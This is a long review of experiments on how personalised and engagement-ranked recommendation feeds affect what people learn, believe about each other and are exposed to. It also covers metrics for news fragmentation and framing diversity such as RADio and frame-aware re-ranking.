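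The self-directed group's results suggest that the freedom to skip material does little harm by itself. Its members could ignore features too, but they studied the categories and features fairly evenly and showed no sign of doing worse than the control group. This fits earlier evidence, reviewed in *Children's subjective uncertainty-driven sampling behaviour*, that people usually learn more when they choose their own information. In one of the reviewed experiments, adults learning new words could stop seeing words they had already worked out and concentrate on the others. A system tuned to predicted engagement instead selects items like those that drew a response before, whether or not the person has anything left to learn from them.

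### Would it help to know about the selection?

If people go wrong because they don't know how a system chose their examples, telling them might make them more careful. Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, tested part of this idea in an online experiment with 200 people. Everyone read the same reviews, but some participants read that the reviews were an overall summary, and others that a system had filtered them to suit their preferences. The second group felt less confident in their decisions, which the researchers attribute to doubts about the system's purpose and whether the information was complete.

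The label therefore made people more sceptical, but the experiment measured their confidence, not their knowledge. Because the reviews were identical, it can't show whether people become sceptical in the right cases. A warning that lowered confidence in everything, including correct beliefs, would be little help.

People may also struggle to notice an influence that no one points out. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with several algorithms and then rated how much each had influenced them. They reported more influence from an accurate algorithm than from a biased one, although both had shifted their answers by equal amounts. These algorithms were not personalised, but users who similarly underestimate a biased feed's influence would have trouble correcting for it.

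### How far the alien result extends

People usually know something about a real subject already. That knowledge could protect them, since someone who knows that a country makes comedies won't conclude from a run of thrillers that it doesn't. It could also make their understanding worse if they prefer items that confirm what they believe. The aliens had no emotional content, so the experiment can't show what happens when a feed favours posts that make people angry.

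The link between confidence and error may not hold generally. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, a study of real headlines, people were better at telling whether a headline was true when they were more confident about it. People who were overconfident in general, as measured by an unrelated visual task, were worse at it. No algorithm picked the headlines for individual readers. Confidence may be a useful guide on familiar subjects and fail mainly where people have seen almost nothing, as was the case for the personalised groups with some of the aliens.

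Research with real rocks supports the narrower point that learners can be unaware of how the arrangement of examples affects them. In *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, people learnt to identify rock types better when the types were mixed than when they came in blocks of one type, yet both groups were about equally confident that they could identify new rocks. Written descriptions of the rocks' features raised confidence without improving performance. A recommender system that follows one thriller with another produces something like a block, but the rock experiments involved no personalisation and everyone saw every type.

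The alien experiment also leaves open whether personalisation or the aim of increasing engagement caused the confident errors, because the algorithm combined the two. No group saw a shared set of aliens chosen because most people clicked on them, or a personalised set chosen to fill gaps in their knowledge. A shared selection that left out the same categories might have produced the same errors in everyone. People given a personalised selection that favoured unfamiliar categories might have learned more than the control group.

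Finally, the planned comparisons were all with a control group that had to uncover every feature, which no reader of a real news site has to do. It is fairer to compare the personalised groups with the self-directed group. In the table above, the personalised learners seem to have done worse, but there were only 20 people in each group for each arrangement, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

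### A reading app that children used more

A large trial of personalised selection in education took place on Freadom, an app that helps Indian children aged 3 to 12 learn to read English. The app consists mainly of short illustrated stories, most with a quiz. Before the trial, human editors chose the stories in its "Recommended Story" section, and all children in the same grade got the same selection.

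In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) replaced the editors' choices in that section with an algorithm's for a random subset of children over two weeks. The algorithm predicted how much each child would engage with each story, using patterns in what the children had read before, and ranked the stories from highest prediction to lowest. Because the algorithm needed a long reading history, the trial included only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7,750 children took part.

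The main outcome was an engagement score. Each story counted as 1 if the child finished it, 0.5 if they started but did not finish it, and 0.3 if they only opened its description. The figures below are increases over the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

| | In the personalised section | Across the whole app |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 60% (17) | 14% (7) |
| Stories finished | 78% (26) | 19% (8) |
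| Time spent | 87% (25) | 20% (9) |

The app-wide column matters more for the children, because they could have read more in the personalised section just by reading less elsewhere in the app. They read 14% more in total, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from just above zero to about 28%.

Agrawal and colleagues state that the trial did not measure learning and that they don't know what the children gave up to spend more time on the app. The extra reading would probably help a child's English if it replaced a cartoon, but might not if it replaced a better lesson. The company behind Freadom assumes that more reading on the app helps children reach their goals, but the trial didn't test this. The 2026 paper follows the children for longer but again reports engagement.

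That premise is still more plausible for Freadom than for the aliens. A child can practise reading with almost any story at the right level, so one who reads only about animals may still become a better reader, whereas someone trying to learn the range of a subject needs to see that range. But an easy story counts as much as a hard one towards the engagement score, so an algorithm that learnt to offer easy stories could raise the score while teaching less. The apps' quizzes wouldn't show which group had learnt more, because the two groups read different stories and a higher mark might only mean an easier quiz. Both groups would have to take the same reading test.

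As in the alien experiment, two things changed at once. The editors chose the same stories for every child in a grade, on educational grounds, while the algorithm chose different stories for each child, based on predicted engagement. Children with unusual tastes gained substantially more than those who liked popular stories, which suggests that personalisation caused much of the gain. If the algorithm had simply given everyone the most popular stories, the children who liked those stories would have gained more.

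The later paper tracked the system over five months by using the eligibility threshold that decided which children received personalised recommendations. For children who joined the system during this period, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. But the gains came mostly in a child's first weeks and shrank as the child used up the best-matching stories. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories had become the limit, which a better algorithm would not have fixed. If extra reading does improve children's English, most of that benefit would presumably come early too.

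### Tests of knowledge with real material

Much of the research on personalised selection measures what people consume. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki and colleagues, 2025) finds that most of the extra viewing from Netflix's recommendations comes from matching films and programmes to the right people, and less from simply displaying the titles. This is evidence that personalisation finds things people will watch, but it doesn't show what they know afterwards. *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture* (Dolan, 2020) describes an experiment with a politically personalised news app. Users liked the personalised app more, and personalisation may have drawn their attention away from high-quality mainstream sources. Attention to good sources might affect what people know, but it is not a measure of their knowledge.

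Studies of learning from real material have had mixed results. *Content learning on websites* (2011) draws on two experiments with a health-information site and argues that personalised information succeeds because visitors learn more of the content. It also argues that reducing visitors' effort does not always help.

This needn't conflict with the alien result, because whether personalisation helps depends on what the test covers. In every group in Bahg and colleagues' study, participants did better on the kinds of alien they had seen more of. Similarly, a patient who reads only about diabetes may know more about it than someone who read a general health guide, but less about other health topics. The personalised selection has worked if the patient wanted to learn about diabetes, but it does harm if they wanted an overview or wrongly believe they have one.

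Schools offer a test of personalisation that aims at learning rather than engagement. School of One, a programme in New York City, personalised pupils' maths instruction. ASCD's *Personalization vs. How People Learn* quotes an evaluation that compared the programme's results with those of the teaching pupils would otherwise have had. The evaluation found neither very large gains nor large losses in the first two years, though there may have been a modest effect in either direction. This suggests that personalising for learning instead of engagement doesn't guarantee that pupils will learn much more.

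For social media, the closest evidence comes from Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment, which found that alternative rankings had no detectable effect on news knowledge. All the feeds were personalised, including the unchanged ones, so the experiment tested a change in the ranking's target and not the difference between personalised and shared selection. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports, from a group experiment, that how a feed is sorted can affect accuracy when people form their beliefs together. A direct test of personalised news would give one group individual selections and another a common selection, both optimised for the same target, then ask both groups the same questions about events chosen independently of what the feeds showed.

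## Does engagement ranking distort what people believe about facts and about each other?

People who know of the same event can still interpret it differently, because each person's interpretation depends partly on what they think others believe. Suppose two neighbours from rival parties both accept an election result, but each thinks the other's party wants to overturn it. They have a reason to distrust each other despite agreeing about the result, and a survey of only their own opinions would not reveal it.

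Psychologists use the term "perceived norms" for people's beliefs about what is usual or acceptable in a group. Descriptive norms concern what people do, such as how many posts on a platform are hostile, while prescriptive norms concern what people approve of, such as whether they find hostile posts acceptable. Someone can be right about one kind of norm and wrong about the other.

### How a few accounts can stand in for everyone

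Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) argue that people are inclined to learn from prestigious individuals and from information that is moral, emotional or about their own group. Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* explains why this once served people well. Successful people were worth copying, and a group that noticed rule-breakers could keep cooperating. But posts with these qualities also draw responses, so ranking by predicted engagement shows more of them. Readers will misjudge their community if they treat the feed as a fair sample of it.

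A small number of very active users can cause much of the distortion. On a hypothetical platform, 1,000 ordinary users each post once a day, and 4% of their posts are hostile. Ten other users each post 30 times a day, and 20% of their posts are hostile. The ordinary users write 40 hostile posts and the very active ones write 60, which together make up about 8% of the day's 1,300 posts. If the ranking makes a hostile post twice as likely to appear as any other, hostile posts fill about 14% of the feed. A reader might conclude that one in seven of a typical user's posts is hostile, when the figure for an ordinary user is one in 25. Without the ranking, hostile posts would still fill about 8% of the feed.

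Readers can also misjudge single posts. In a survey of Twitter users, Brady found that observers tended to see more outrage in posts than the people who wrote them reported feeling. People may therefore overestimate anger even in an unranked feed.

Researchers can show that a feed distorts a perceived norm only if they also measure the real norm, as a referee points out in the peer-review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Suppose people with a chronological feed estimate the acceptability of divisive posts at 60 out of 100, and people with an engagement-ranked feed estimate it at 70. If the true figure is 85, the engagement ranking has brought estimates closer to the truth, though without that figure the 10-point gap could look like distortion.

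### Three feeds on Bluesky

The referee was reviewing the plan for a field experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. *Nature* handled it as a registered report, which means that referees assessed the design before the researchers collected the data. William Brady, Meriel Doyle and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 US citizens who already used Bluesky and identified as Democrats or Republicans, and assigned each of them at random to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

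- The engagement-based feed started from the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. It then picked those most similar to posts the person had engaged with before.
- The reverse-chronological feed had a mix of content that closely matched that of Bluesky as a whole.
- The "diversified extremity" feed resembled the engagement-based feed but treated political posts differently. It moved toxic posts and posts by "super-posters" down and constructive posts up. A super-poster was anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, which is roughly the most active 1%.

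Software identified toxic posts, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. Participants agreed to log in twice a day and answer a weekly survey. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 took part long enough to count as completing the study, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the feeds.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that engagement ranking amplified moral outrage and political content most, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. The nearly 80% figure probably describes moral outrage, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives the post-election increase in political posts as 57.3%. These increases are relative, so if a quarter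 of the posts in a chronological feed were political, a 57.3% increase would bring the share to about 39%.

The experiment also provides some evidence on whether personalisation or the engagement target was responsible. In the feeds overall, posts from accounts the user did not follow, which the system picked for their popularity across Bluesky, were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts the user followed. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from unfollowed accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. This suggests that selecting posts by their popularity across Bluesky did more to spread toxic posts than each user's own network did. The evidence is indirect, though, because people may choose to follow politer accounts.

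The diversified extremity feed contained less toxicity and less moral outrage than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight attributes this to downranking the loudest accounts without moderating content, but the ranking formula also penalised toxic political posts directly, so some of the fall in toxicity was by design. The fall in outrage is more informative because the formula contained no term for outrage. The experiment can't show how much of that fall came from the penalty on super-posters and how much from the penalty on toxicity.

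The new feed was designed to promote constructive posts but ended up with slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues give two reasons. Super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other people on average, as well as more toxic ones, so penalising super-posters removed both. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified.

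### What participants believed about each other

People with the engagement-based feed thought partisans disliked each other more. According to Northwestern University, they came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. Their own positions on six political issues did not become detectably more extreme, with an estimated difference of about half a point on a 100-point scale and a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The experiment could not have detected a small change in how people themselves felt about the other party. Referees had warned that the sample was too small for that, and the researchers made perceived hostility a main outcome instead.

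The results for norms were less expected. Each week, participants estimated what percentage of posts on Bluesky were political and what percentage were toxic. They also rated how acceptable they found toxic political posts and how acceptable they thought other users found them. The table gives the average error before the election, in points on 100-point scales. Positive numbers are overestimates.

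| | Reverse-chronological | Engagement-based | Diversified extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political | +37 | +33 | +33 |
| Share of posts that are toxic | +33 | +29 | +31 |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts | +2 | −3 | 0 |

All three groups greatly overestimated how political and how toxic Bluesky was. About 6% of posts were toxic, so an error of 33 points means people put the figure at nearly 40%. The engagement ranking in the experiment can't explain this, because people with the chronological feed made the largest errors. They may have formed their impressions earlier, or on other platforms.

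People with the engagement-based feed saw more political and toxic posts, but before the election they gave slightly lower estimates of how common such posts were. After the election, their raw estimates no longer differed significantly from those of the chronological group. In a pooled version of the pre-election result, the engagement group's lower score means a smaller error, because the scores record whether people guessed too high or too low and the average was well above zero. The study's supplement instead describes this result as a loss of accuracy.

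The engagement-based feed did make people's beliefs about how acceptable others find toxic posts less accurate, but in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted. Participants underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts, rating it about five points lower than the chronological group did, both before and after the election. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but the figures and Kellogg Insight's account both support this direction. The diversified extremity feed brought these ratings closer to the truth, though the difference from the engagement-based feed was only marginal after the election. That feed did not improve estimates of how common toxic posts were.

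Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that people see toxic posts alongside the arguments they provoke, and infer from those arguments that the community disapproves. A simpler explanation also fits the survey answers: participants may have grown tired of toxic posts and assumed that everyone else felt the same. Their own tolerance of such posts was about four points lower with the engagement-based feed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same toxic posts and varying whether the critical replies were visible.

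None of this had much effect on what people did. Northwestern reports no significant change in participants' own posting, liking or sharing. More detailed results in the supplement are mixed, but people with the engagement-based feed interacted with toxic posts 1.6 percentage points less than the chronological group. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly moralised posts, so an effect on the few who did would have been hard to detect. People logged in about equally often with all three feeds. After the election, those with the diversified extremity feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

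Bluesky's users lean left, and daily activity on the platform grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024. People who had joined since September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users. All three groups experienced these changes, so they don't explain the differences between the feeds, but the same ranking might have different effects on a more settled platform.

### A different result in the laboratory

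*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies in which a total of 7,295 participants used a simulated social media site. Engagement ranking amplified political posts that were moral, emotional or favourable to the reader's own side, both in the simulation and on Bluesky. Participants overestimated how common it was to post such content, and these overestimates statistically accounted for a greater intention to post similar content themselves.

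The laboratory studies and the Bluesky field experiment found that engagement ranking had similar effects on what people saw but different effects on what they learned from it. The ranking raised laboratory participants' estimates of how common charged posts were, but on Bluesky it slightly lowered estimates for political and toxic posts before the election. Laboratory participants also said they would post more of this content, while Bluesky users' behaviour hardly changed.

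Differences in what participants already knew could explain part of this. Someone in a simulation can learn only from the feed, much like the people who studied invented aliens. The Bluesky participants already had strong and mistaken impressions of the platform, which eight weeks of a new feed might not change. The wording of the question may also have mattered. The researchers had planned to ask about "your Bluesky social network", but a referee pointed out that people might describe their own feed, so the researchers asked about Bluesky as a whole.

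The findings on behaviour are easier to reconcile. It is easier to say you would post something than to post it in front of friends and strangers. The simulation also randomly assigned feeds but not beliefs about norms, so the link between those beliefs and people's intentions could have another cause. The field result is the better guide to what an existing user will do over two months. Neither set of studies covers someone who joins a platform knowing nothing about it and stays for years.

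The laboratory studies also tested a bridging algorithm, which favours content that people on both sides approve of. It reduced charged content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was, so a feed that hides real anger can misinform people about each other too.

### Agreement and accuracy

The most relevant experiment on beliefs about facts is in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024). It was designed to measure agreement and accuracy separately. The figures below come from the 2024 paper, though a newer version appeared in 2026.

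The researchers first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics, with half for a claim and half against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. They upvoted 57% of the posts that supported their existing view and 24% of those that opposed it. Posts that were more toxic drew more votes.

A second group of 995 people gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and answered again. The ranking determined which three posts they read:

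| Ranking | Posts shown to a liberal participant |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes of any kind, up or down, from everyone |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from liberals |
| Bridging-based | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most conservative upvotes and liberal passes combined |

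Conservatives saw the reverse under the two personalised rankings, personalised engagement and intelligence-based. Intelligence-based ranking is meant to highlight arguments that one side values and the other overlooks, and so make the group's combined judgement more accurate.

Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that nobody could check at the time, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. (It was.) For the opinions, Burton and colleagues measured agreement by the variance of people's answers, which falls as the answers move closer together. For the forecasts, they scored the truth as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and calculated two kinds of error:

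collective error = (truth − average answer)²

individual error = average of (truth − each person's answer)²

These definitions imply that individual error = collective error + variance. Agreement and accuracy are therefore related, but a group can gain one without the other. Suppose four people estimate the chance of an event that does happen, so the correct answer is 100.

| Answers | Variance | Collective error | Individual error |
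|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 20, 40, 60, 80 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| All agree on the average: 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All agree on a worse answer: 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Still divided, but better informed: 40, 60, 80, 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |

The group in the second row has reached full agreement, but its combined judgement is no better than before. The last group disagrees as much as it did at the start but is much closer to the truth. Burton and colleagues give the example of whether seas will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. That question has a factual answer, so steering everyone towards one view has no value unless the view is right. On a question of values, such as what to do about the rise, agreement may be valuable in itself.

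To compare the rankings, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated groups of 100 people from each condition. They then calculated how often a group with one ranking improved more than a group with another. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| How often this ranking did better than… | Random | Engagement | Personalised engagement | The other alternative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging-based, on agreement | 35% | 38% | 65% | 33% |
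| Intelligence-based, on collective accuracy | 67% | 17% | 60% | 57% |
| Intelligence-based, on individual accuracy | 80% | 25% | 72% | 59% |

Personalised engagement ranking came last on all three measures. Yet participants rated its posts as more insightful than those in any other feed, and gave them the most upvotes and fewest downvotes. As in the alien experiment, people were largely unaware that the selection was bad for them.

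Bridging-based and intelligence-based ranking each beat personalised engagement ranking at the task they were designed for, but neither was the best at its task. Bridging-based ranking produced less agreement than a random selection of posts. According to the University of Copenhagen summary, intelligence-based ranking led to more accurate judgements than engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures this holds only for personalised engagement ranking. Ordinary engagement ranking, which showed everyone the same posts, led to more accurate judgements than intelligence-based ranking, although participants found its posts the least civil and the most emotional.

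Comparing the two engagement rankings suggests that showing people what their own side approved of caused the damage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the rankings also counted different votes. The ordinary ranking counted downvotes as engagement, so a post that one side hated could rank highly, while the personalised ranking counted only upvotes from the reader's own side. A cleaner test would compare showing everyone the most upvoted posts with showing each side the posts it upvoted most.

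The accuracy results come from only three forecasts. Everyone given the ordinary engagement ranking read the same nine posts about them, so if those posts argued for what later came true, the ranking would look good by luck. Burton and colleagues report that the results varied greatly between topics. Each ranking also had only about 200 participants, so the simulated groups of 100 overlapped heavily. Results varied between these groups about as much as they would between repeats of the whole experiment, so a figure of 60% or 65% is weak evidence that a repeat would come out the same way.

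The participants also had to read the posts and answered straight away. Outside an experiment, the effect depends on how much of this material people see. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and argue that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and that algorithms are not the main cause of that exposure. The Bluesky experiment shows that engagement ranking can considerably increase exposure to outrage, but it did not measure whether the posts were true.

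The measure of agreement is also narrow. Two people who both give 70 to the claim that religion has been good for humanity count as fully agreeing, even if one is thinking of charity and the other of social order. They may have read quite different accounts of the subject.

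## How can researchers measure whether people see the same stories and framings?

Two people can give the same survey answer without having read about the same events or seen the same explanations of them. Researchers therefore compare the articles that a recommender system offers to different people. They usually start by counting shared stories, which software can recognise more reliably than framings.

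### Counting shared stories

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, proposed a fragmentation score to measure whether users see the same stories. It is 0 when two users get the same stories and 1 when they have none in common. The score for a whole audience is the average over every pair of users.

The score counts story chains, which are sets of articles about the same event or issue. If it counted individual articles, two neighbours who read about an election result in different newspapers would seem to have nothing in common, although both know who won. Counting broad categories such as "politics" would overstate what they have in common if one read only about the election and the other only about a tax bill.

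In this invented example, three users each get four stories:

| Place in the list | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Election | Election | Cup final |
| 2 | Flood | Flood | Film festival |
| 3 | Rail strike | Murder trial | Royal wedding |
| 4 | Budget | New vaccine | Heatwave |

The simplest version of the score is the share of stories that two users don't have in common. A and B share two of their four stories, so they score 0.5. Neither shares anything with C, so the other two pairs score 1. The average is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. If A and B had read about the election and the flood in different newspapers, counting articles instead of stories would have raised the average to 1.

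### Giving more weight to the top of the list

The simple version treats all four places alike, but people are less likely to notice stories further down the list. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' original formula accounted for this by comparing the two users' top stories, then their top two, then their top three and so on, giving each comparison less weight than the last. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a formula that also works for things other than stories.

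RADio gives the first story in a list a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then scales the weights to add up to 100%. In a list of four, they come to 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. It compares two lists using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are a story's weights in the two lists, and m is their average. A story with the same weight in both lists adds nothing, while a story that appears in only one list adds half its weight. The score, the square root of the divergence, has the mathematical properties of a distance.

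A and B have the same stories in the top two places, so the stories they don't share hold 28% of the weight in each list. The divergence is 0.28 and the score is 0.53. If the shared stories were in the bottom two places instead, the divergence would be 0.72 and the score 0.85. The average score for all three users is 0.84 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

A million users make about 500 billion pairs, so RADio samples pairs at random. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested it on MSN News logs from autumn 2019. Four recommender systems trained to predict clicks scored between 0.88 and 0.90, and a random selection scored 0.94. A ranking by popularity scored 0.89, although it was not personalised.

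A popularity ranking should give everyone much the same stories if all the lists draw on the same pool. Here, each list could include only articles from one user's log, and many of those articles had so few clicks that ranking them by popularity was close to picking at random. Both probably raised the popularity ranking's fragmentation score. Researchers therefore need to compare a personalised ranking's score with that of an unpersonalised ranking of the same articles, because a high score alone doesn't show that personalisation caused the fragmentation.

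### Sorting articles into stories

The score also depends on how well software sorts articles into story chains. If it splits one event into several stories, people who read about the same event will seem to have read about different ones. If it merges separate events, people's reading will seem to overlap more than it does.

Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations*, measured the size of these errors. They used 1,031 articles that people had already sorted into seven stories, including Ireland's abortion vote and a dam disaster in Brazil. They invented 1,000 users with seven articles each, in three scenarios with known levels of fragmentation, and used several sorting methods to estimate the fragmentation score.

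| Sorting method | Everyone follows the same stories | Mixed habits | Separate groups follow separate stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (the correct score) | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Best method overall, which compares meanings | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Older method, which compares words | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The best method measured fragmentation accurately when it was high but substantially overestimated it when there was none. It had trouble, for example, telling the WikiLeaks trial apart from two other stories about leaked data. The older method barely distinguished between the scenarios. Of the worst methods, one split the seven stories into 868 groups and gave a score of 0.99 in every scenario, while another put nearly all the articles into a single group and gave scores of about 0.

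Polimeno and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the scores to compare how fragmented audiences are, but shouldn't call an audience fragmented from its score alone. Even comparisons need a good method of sorting articles. RADio also sorted the MSN articles by the words they contained, so its gap of about 0.05 between click-trained and random selections is hard to interpret.

The seven stories were also large and mostly easy to tell apart. On a real news site, researchers have to decide whether a trial's opening day and its verdict are one story or two, and treating them as two will give a higher score.

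### The same story, framed differently

Suppose the three users in the example now read only about the flood. Their fragmentation score is 0. But in A's article the flood is blamed on neglected drains, in B's on a warming climate, and in C's on the council's decision to allow houses on a flood plain. If researchers counted each combination of story and framing as a separate item, the score would be 1.

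The extended version of *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) describes low fragmentation as users often getting the same items and therefore understanding them similarly. Similar understanding is plausible when people read the same article, but less so when they read different articles from one story chain, which the fragmentation score treats as the same.

RADio's four other metrics cover some of what fragmentation misses. They use the same formula but compare different things:

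| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The topics or reading difficulty of a user's recommendations, against those of the user's past reading |
| Activation | The emotional intensity of the recommendations, against that of all available articles |
| Representation | The viewpoints in the recommendations, against those in all available articles |
| Alternative voices | The balance of minority and majority voices in the recommendations, against that in all available articles |

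Representation comes closest to measuring framing, but the MSN test used mentions of politicians and parties as a stand-in for viewpoints. Three flood articles that quote the same minister would therefore look identical, even if they framed the flood differently. The stand-in for minority voices was even cruder, because the software counted anyone it couldn't match to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a toolkit for testing news recommenders, includes all five metrics, so these choices matter for other studies too.

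To measure framing directly, researchers have to define it in a way that a person or a program can apply to an article. Many use the definition that the communication scholar Robert Entman published in 1993, which gives framing four functions. Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, illustrate them with an argument about the coronavirus:

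| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the problem | A second wave of infections is approaching |
| Identify the cause | The government's policy is responsible |
| Make a moral judgement | The government responded too late |
| Recommend a remedy | Measures should start automatically when infections reach a set level |

An article may perform only some of the four functions. Two articles can agree on the problem and the cause but recommend different remedies, so under this definition their framings can partly overlap.

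The Media Frames Corpus, a collection of US news articles labelled by hand, takes a simpler approach and gives each article a main frame from a list of 15:

- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence
- policy prescription and evaluation
- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
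- public opinion
- political
- external regulation and reputation
- other

These categories apply to almost any subject, which makes them convenient for training software. But they record an article's angle and leave out its argument. An article claiming that immigration costs taxpayers money and one claiming that it raises tax revenue could both count as economic, although they disagree about whether there is a problem.

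### Re-ranking opinion pieces by framing

Mulder and colleagues were the first to use framing to diversify news recommendations, according to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025). Mulder's team worked with 214 Dutch opinion pieces on Black Lives Matter, the coronavirus, the US elections and big technology companies.

Three experts in journalism and communication marked up an opinion piece by hand. They found the problem mostly in the title and opening paragraphs, the causes and judgements in the body, and the remedies near the end. Mulder and colleagues then used software to identify each of these four framing functions in the matching part of an article. The software calculated how far apart two articles were on each function and combined the four distances into a single diversity score. A re-ranking formula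 balanced this score against relevance.

Ranking articles by diversity alone instead of relevance alone raised the average diversity of a list from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut its relevance from 0.58 to 0.27. The test may overstate the gain in diversity, because it measured diversity partly with the same kind of topic model that the re-ranking used. The re-ranking also picked some articles two to four times as often as the relevance ranking did and reduced the number of publishers, so a wider range of framings can come from fewer publishers.

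Mulder and colleagues then tested the method for two weeks on Blendle, a Dutch news app, with 2,076 users who often clicked on recommendations. Below each of 24 articles, half the users saw the three most relevant opinion pieces and half saw three chosen for diverse framing. For every 100 people who finished the original article, the relevant set drew 31 clicks and the diverse set 25, a significant difference. The two sets did not differ significantly in clicks on individual articles, the share of readers who finished them or the share who marked them as favourites.

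So readers lost some interest in the diverse sets but seemed about as satisfied with the articles they opened. Eighteen of the 24 original articles were about the coronavirus, so the test provides little evidence about other subjects. Mulder and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they had noticed a wider range of views. The recommendations depended on the article, not the reader's history, so the experiment tested diverse framing without personalisation.

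### Framing in a personalised recommender

Dattawad and colleagues added framing to a recommender that does use each reader's history. It scores an article as:

final score = relevance + λ × frame similarity

Relevance measures how close an article's content is to that of articles the user has clicked on. Frame similarity is calculated the same way, but with a second model trained to place articles with the same main frame close together. Both scores use the same scale. A positive λ favours familiar frames, a negative λ favours unfamiliar ones, and 0 leaves framing out.

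Suppose one article scores 1.0 for relevance and 0.8 for frame similarity, and another scores 0.7 and −0.5. With λ at 0, the first article ranks higher. With λ at −0.4, the first falls to 1.0 − 0.32 = 0.68 and the second rises to 0.7 + 0.20 = 0.90, so the second ranks higher.

Dattawad and colleagues tested this on past clicks by 17,888 users of the Brazilian publisher Globo (in Portuguese) and 15,342 users of the Danish publisher Ekstra Bladet. In the table, accuracy is the percentage chance that the system ranks an article the user clicked above one they didn't, so guessing would score 50. Frame difference measures, from 0 to 100, how much the frames in the recommendations differ from those in the user's history.

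| λ | Accuracy, Brazil | Frame difference, Brazil | Accuracy, Denmark | Frame difference, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (unfamiliar frames) | 66.8 | 78.5 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| 0 (framing left out) | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 1.0 (familiar frames) | 73.1 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 65.9 |

The method worked as intended on the Brazilian data. Setting λ to −0.4 produced about 70% of the possible increase in frame difference and about a quarter of the possible loss in accuracy. The Danish results are harder to explain, because favouring familiar frames increased the difference from users' histories about as much as favouring unfamiliar ones.

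The main result was that exposure to frames users had not clicked before rose by up to 50%. With λ at −1, the recommendations contained an average of 1.8 new frames per user in Brazil and 0.20 in Denmark. Danish users had already clicked on articles with an average of 11.8 different frames, compared with 3.8 in Brazil, so far fewer new frames were left to recommend.

These figures depend on software that often mislabels frames, so some of the "new" frames may be mistakes. The classifier chose the right frame for 67% of articles in its own test set and 53% of a separate set of 300 Portuguese articles. If its errors were independent, both labels in a pair of Portuguese articles would be right only 28% of the time. The accuracy tests didn't cover Danish. The classifier did worst on infrequent or abstract frames such as morality, fairness and equality, and quality of life, yet it assigned those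 three frames to 40% of the Brazilian articles and 53% of the Danish ones. It labelled fewer than 1% of articles in either set as political.

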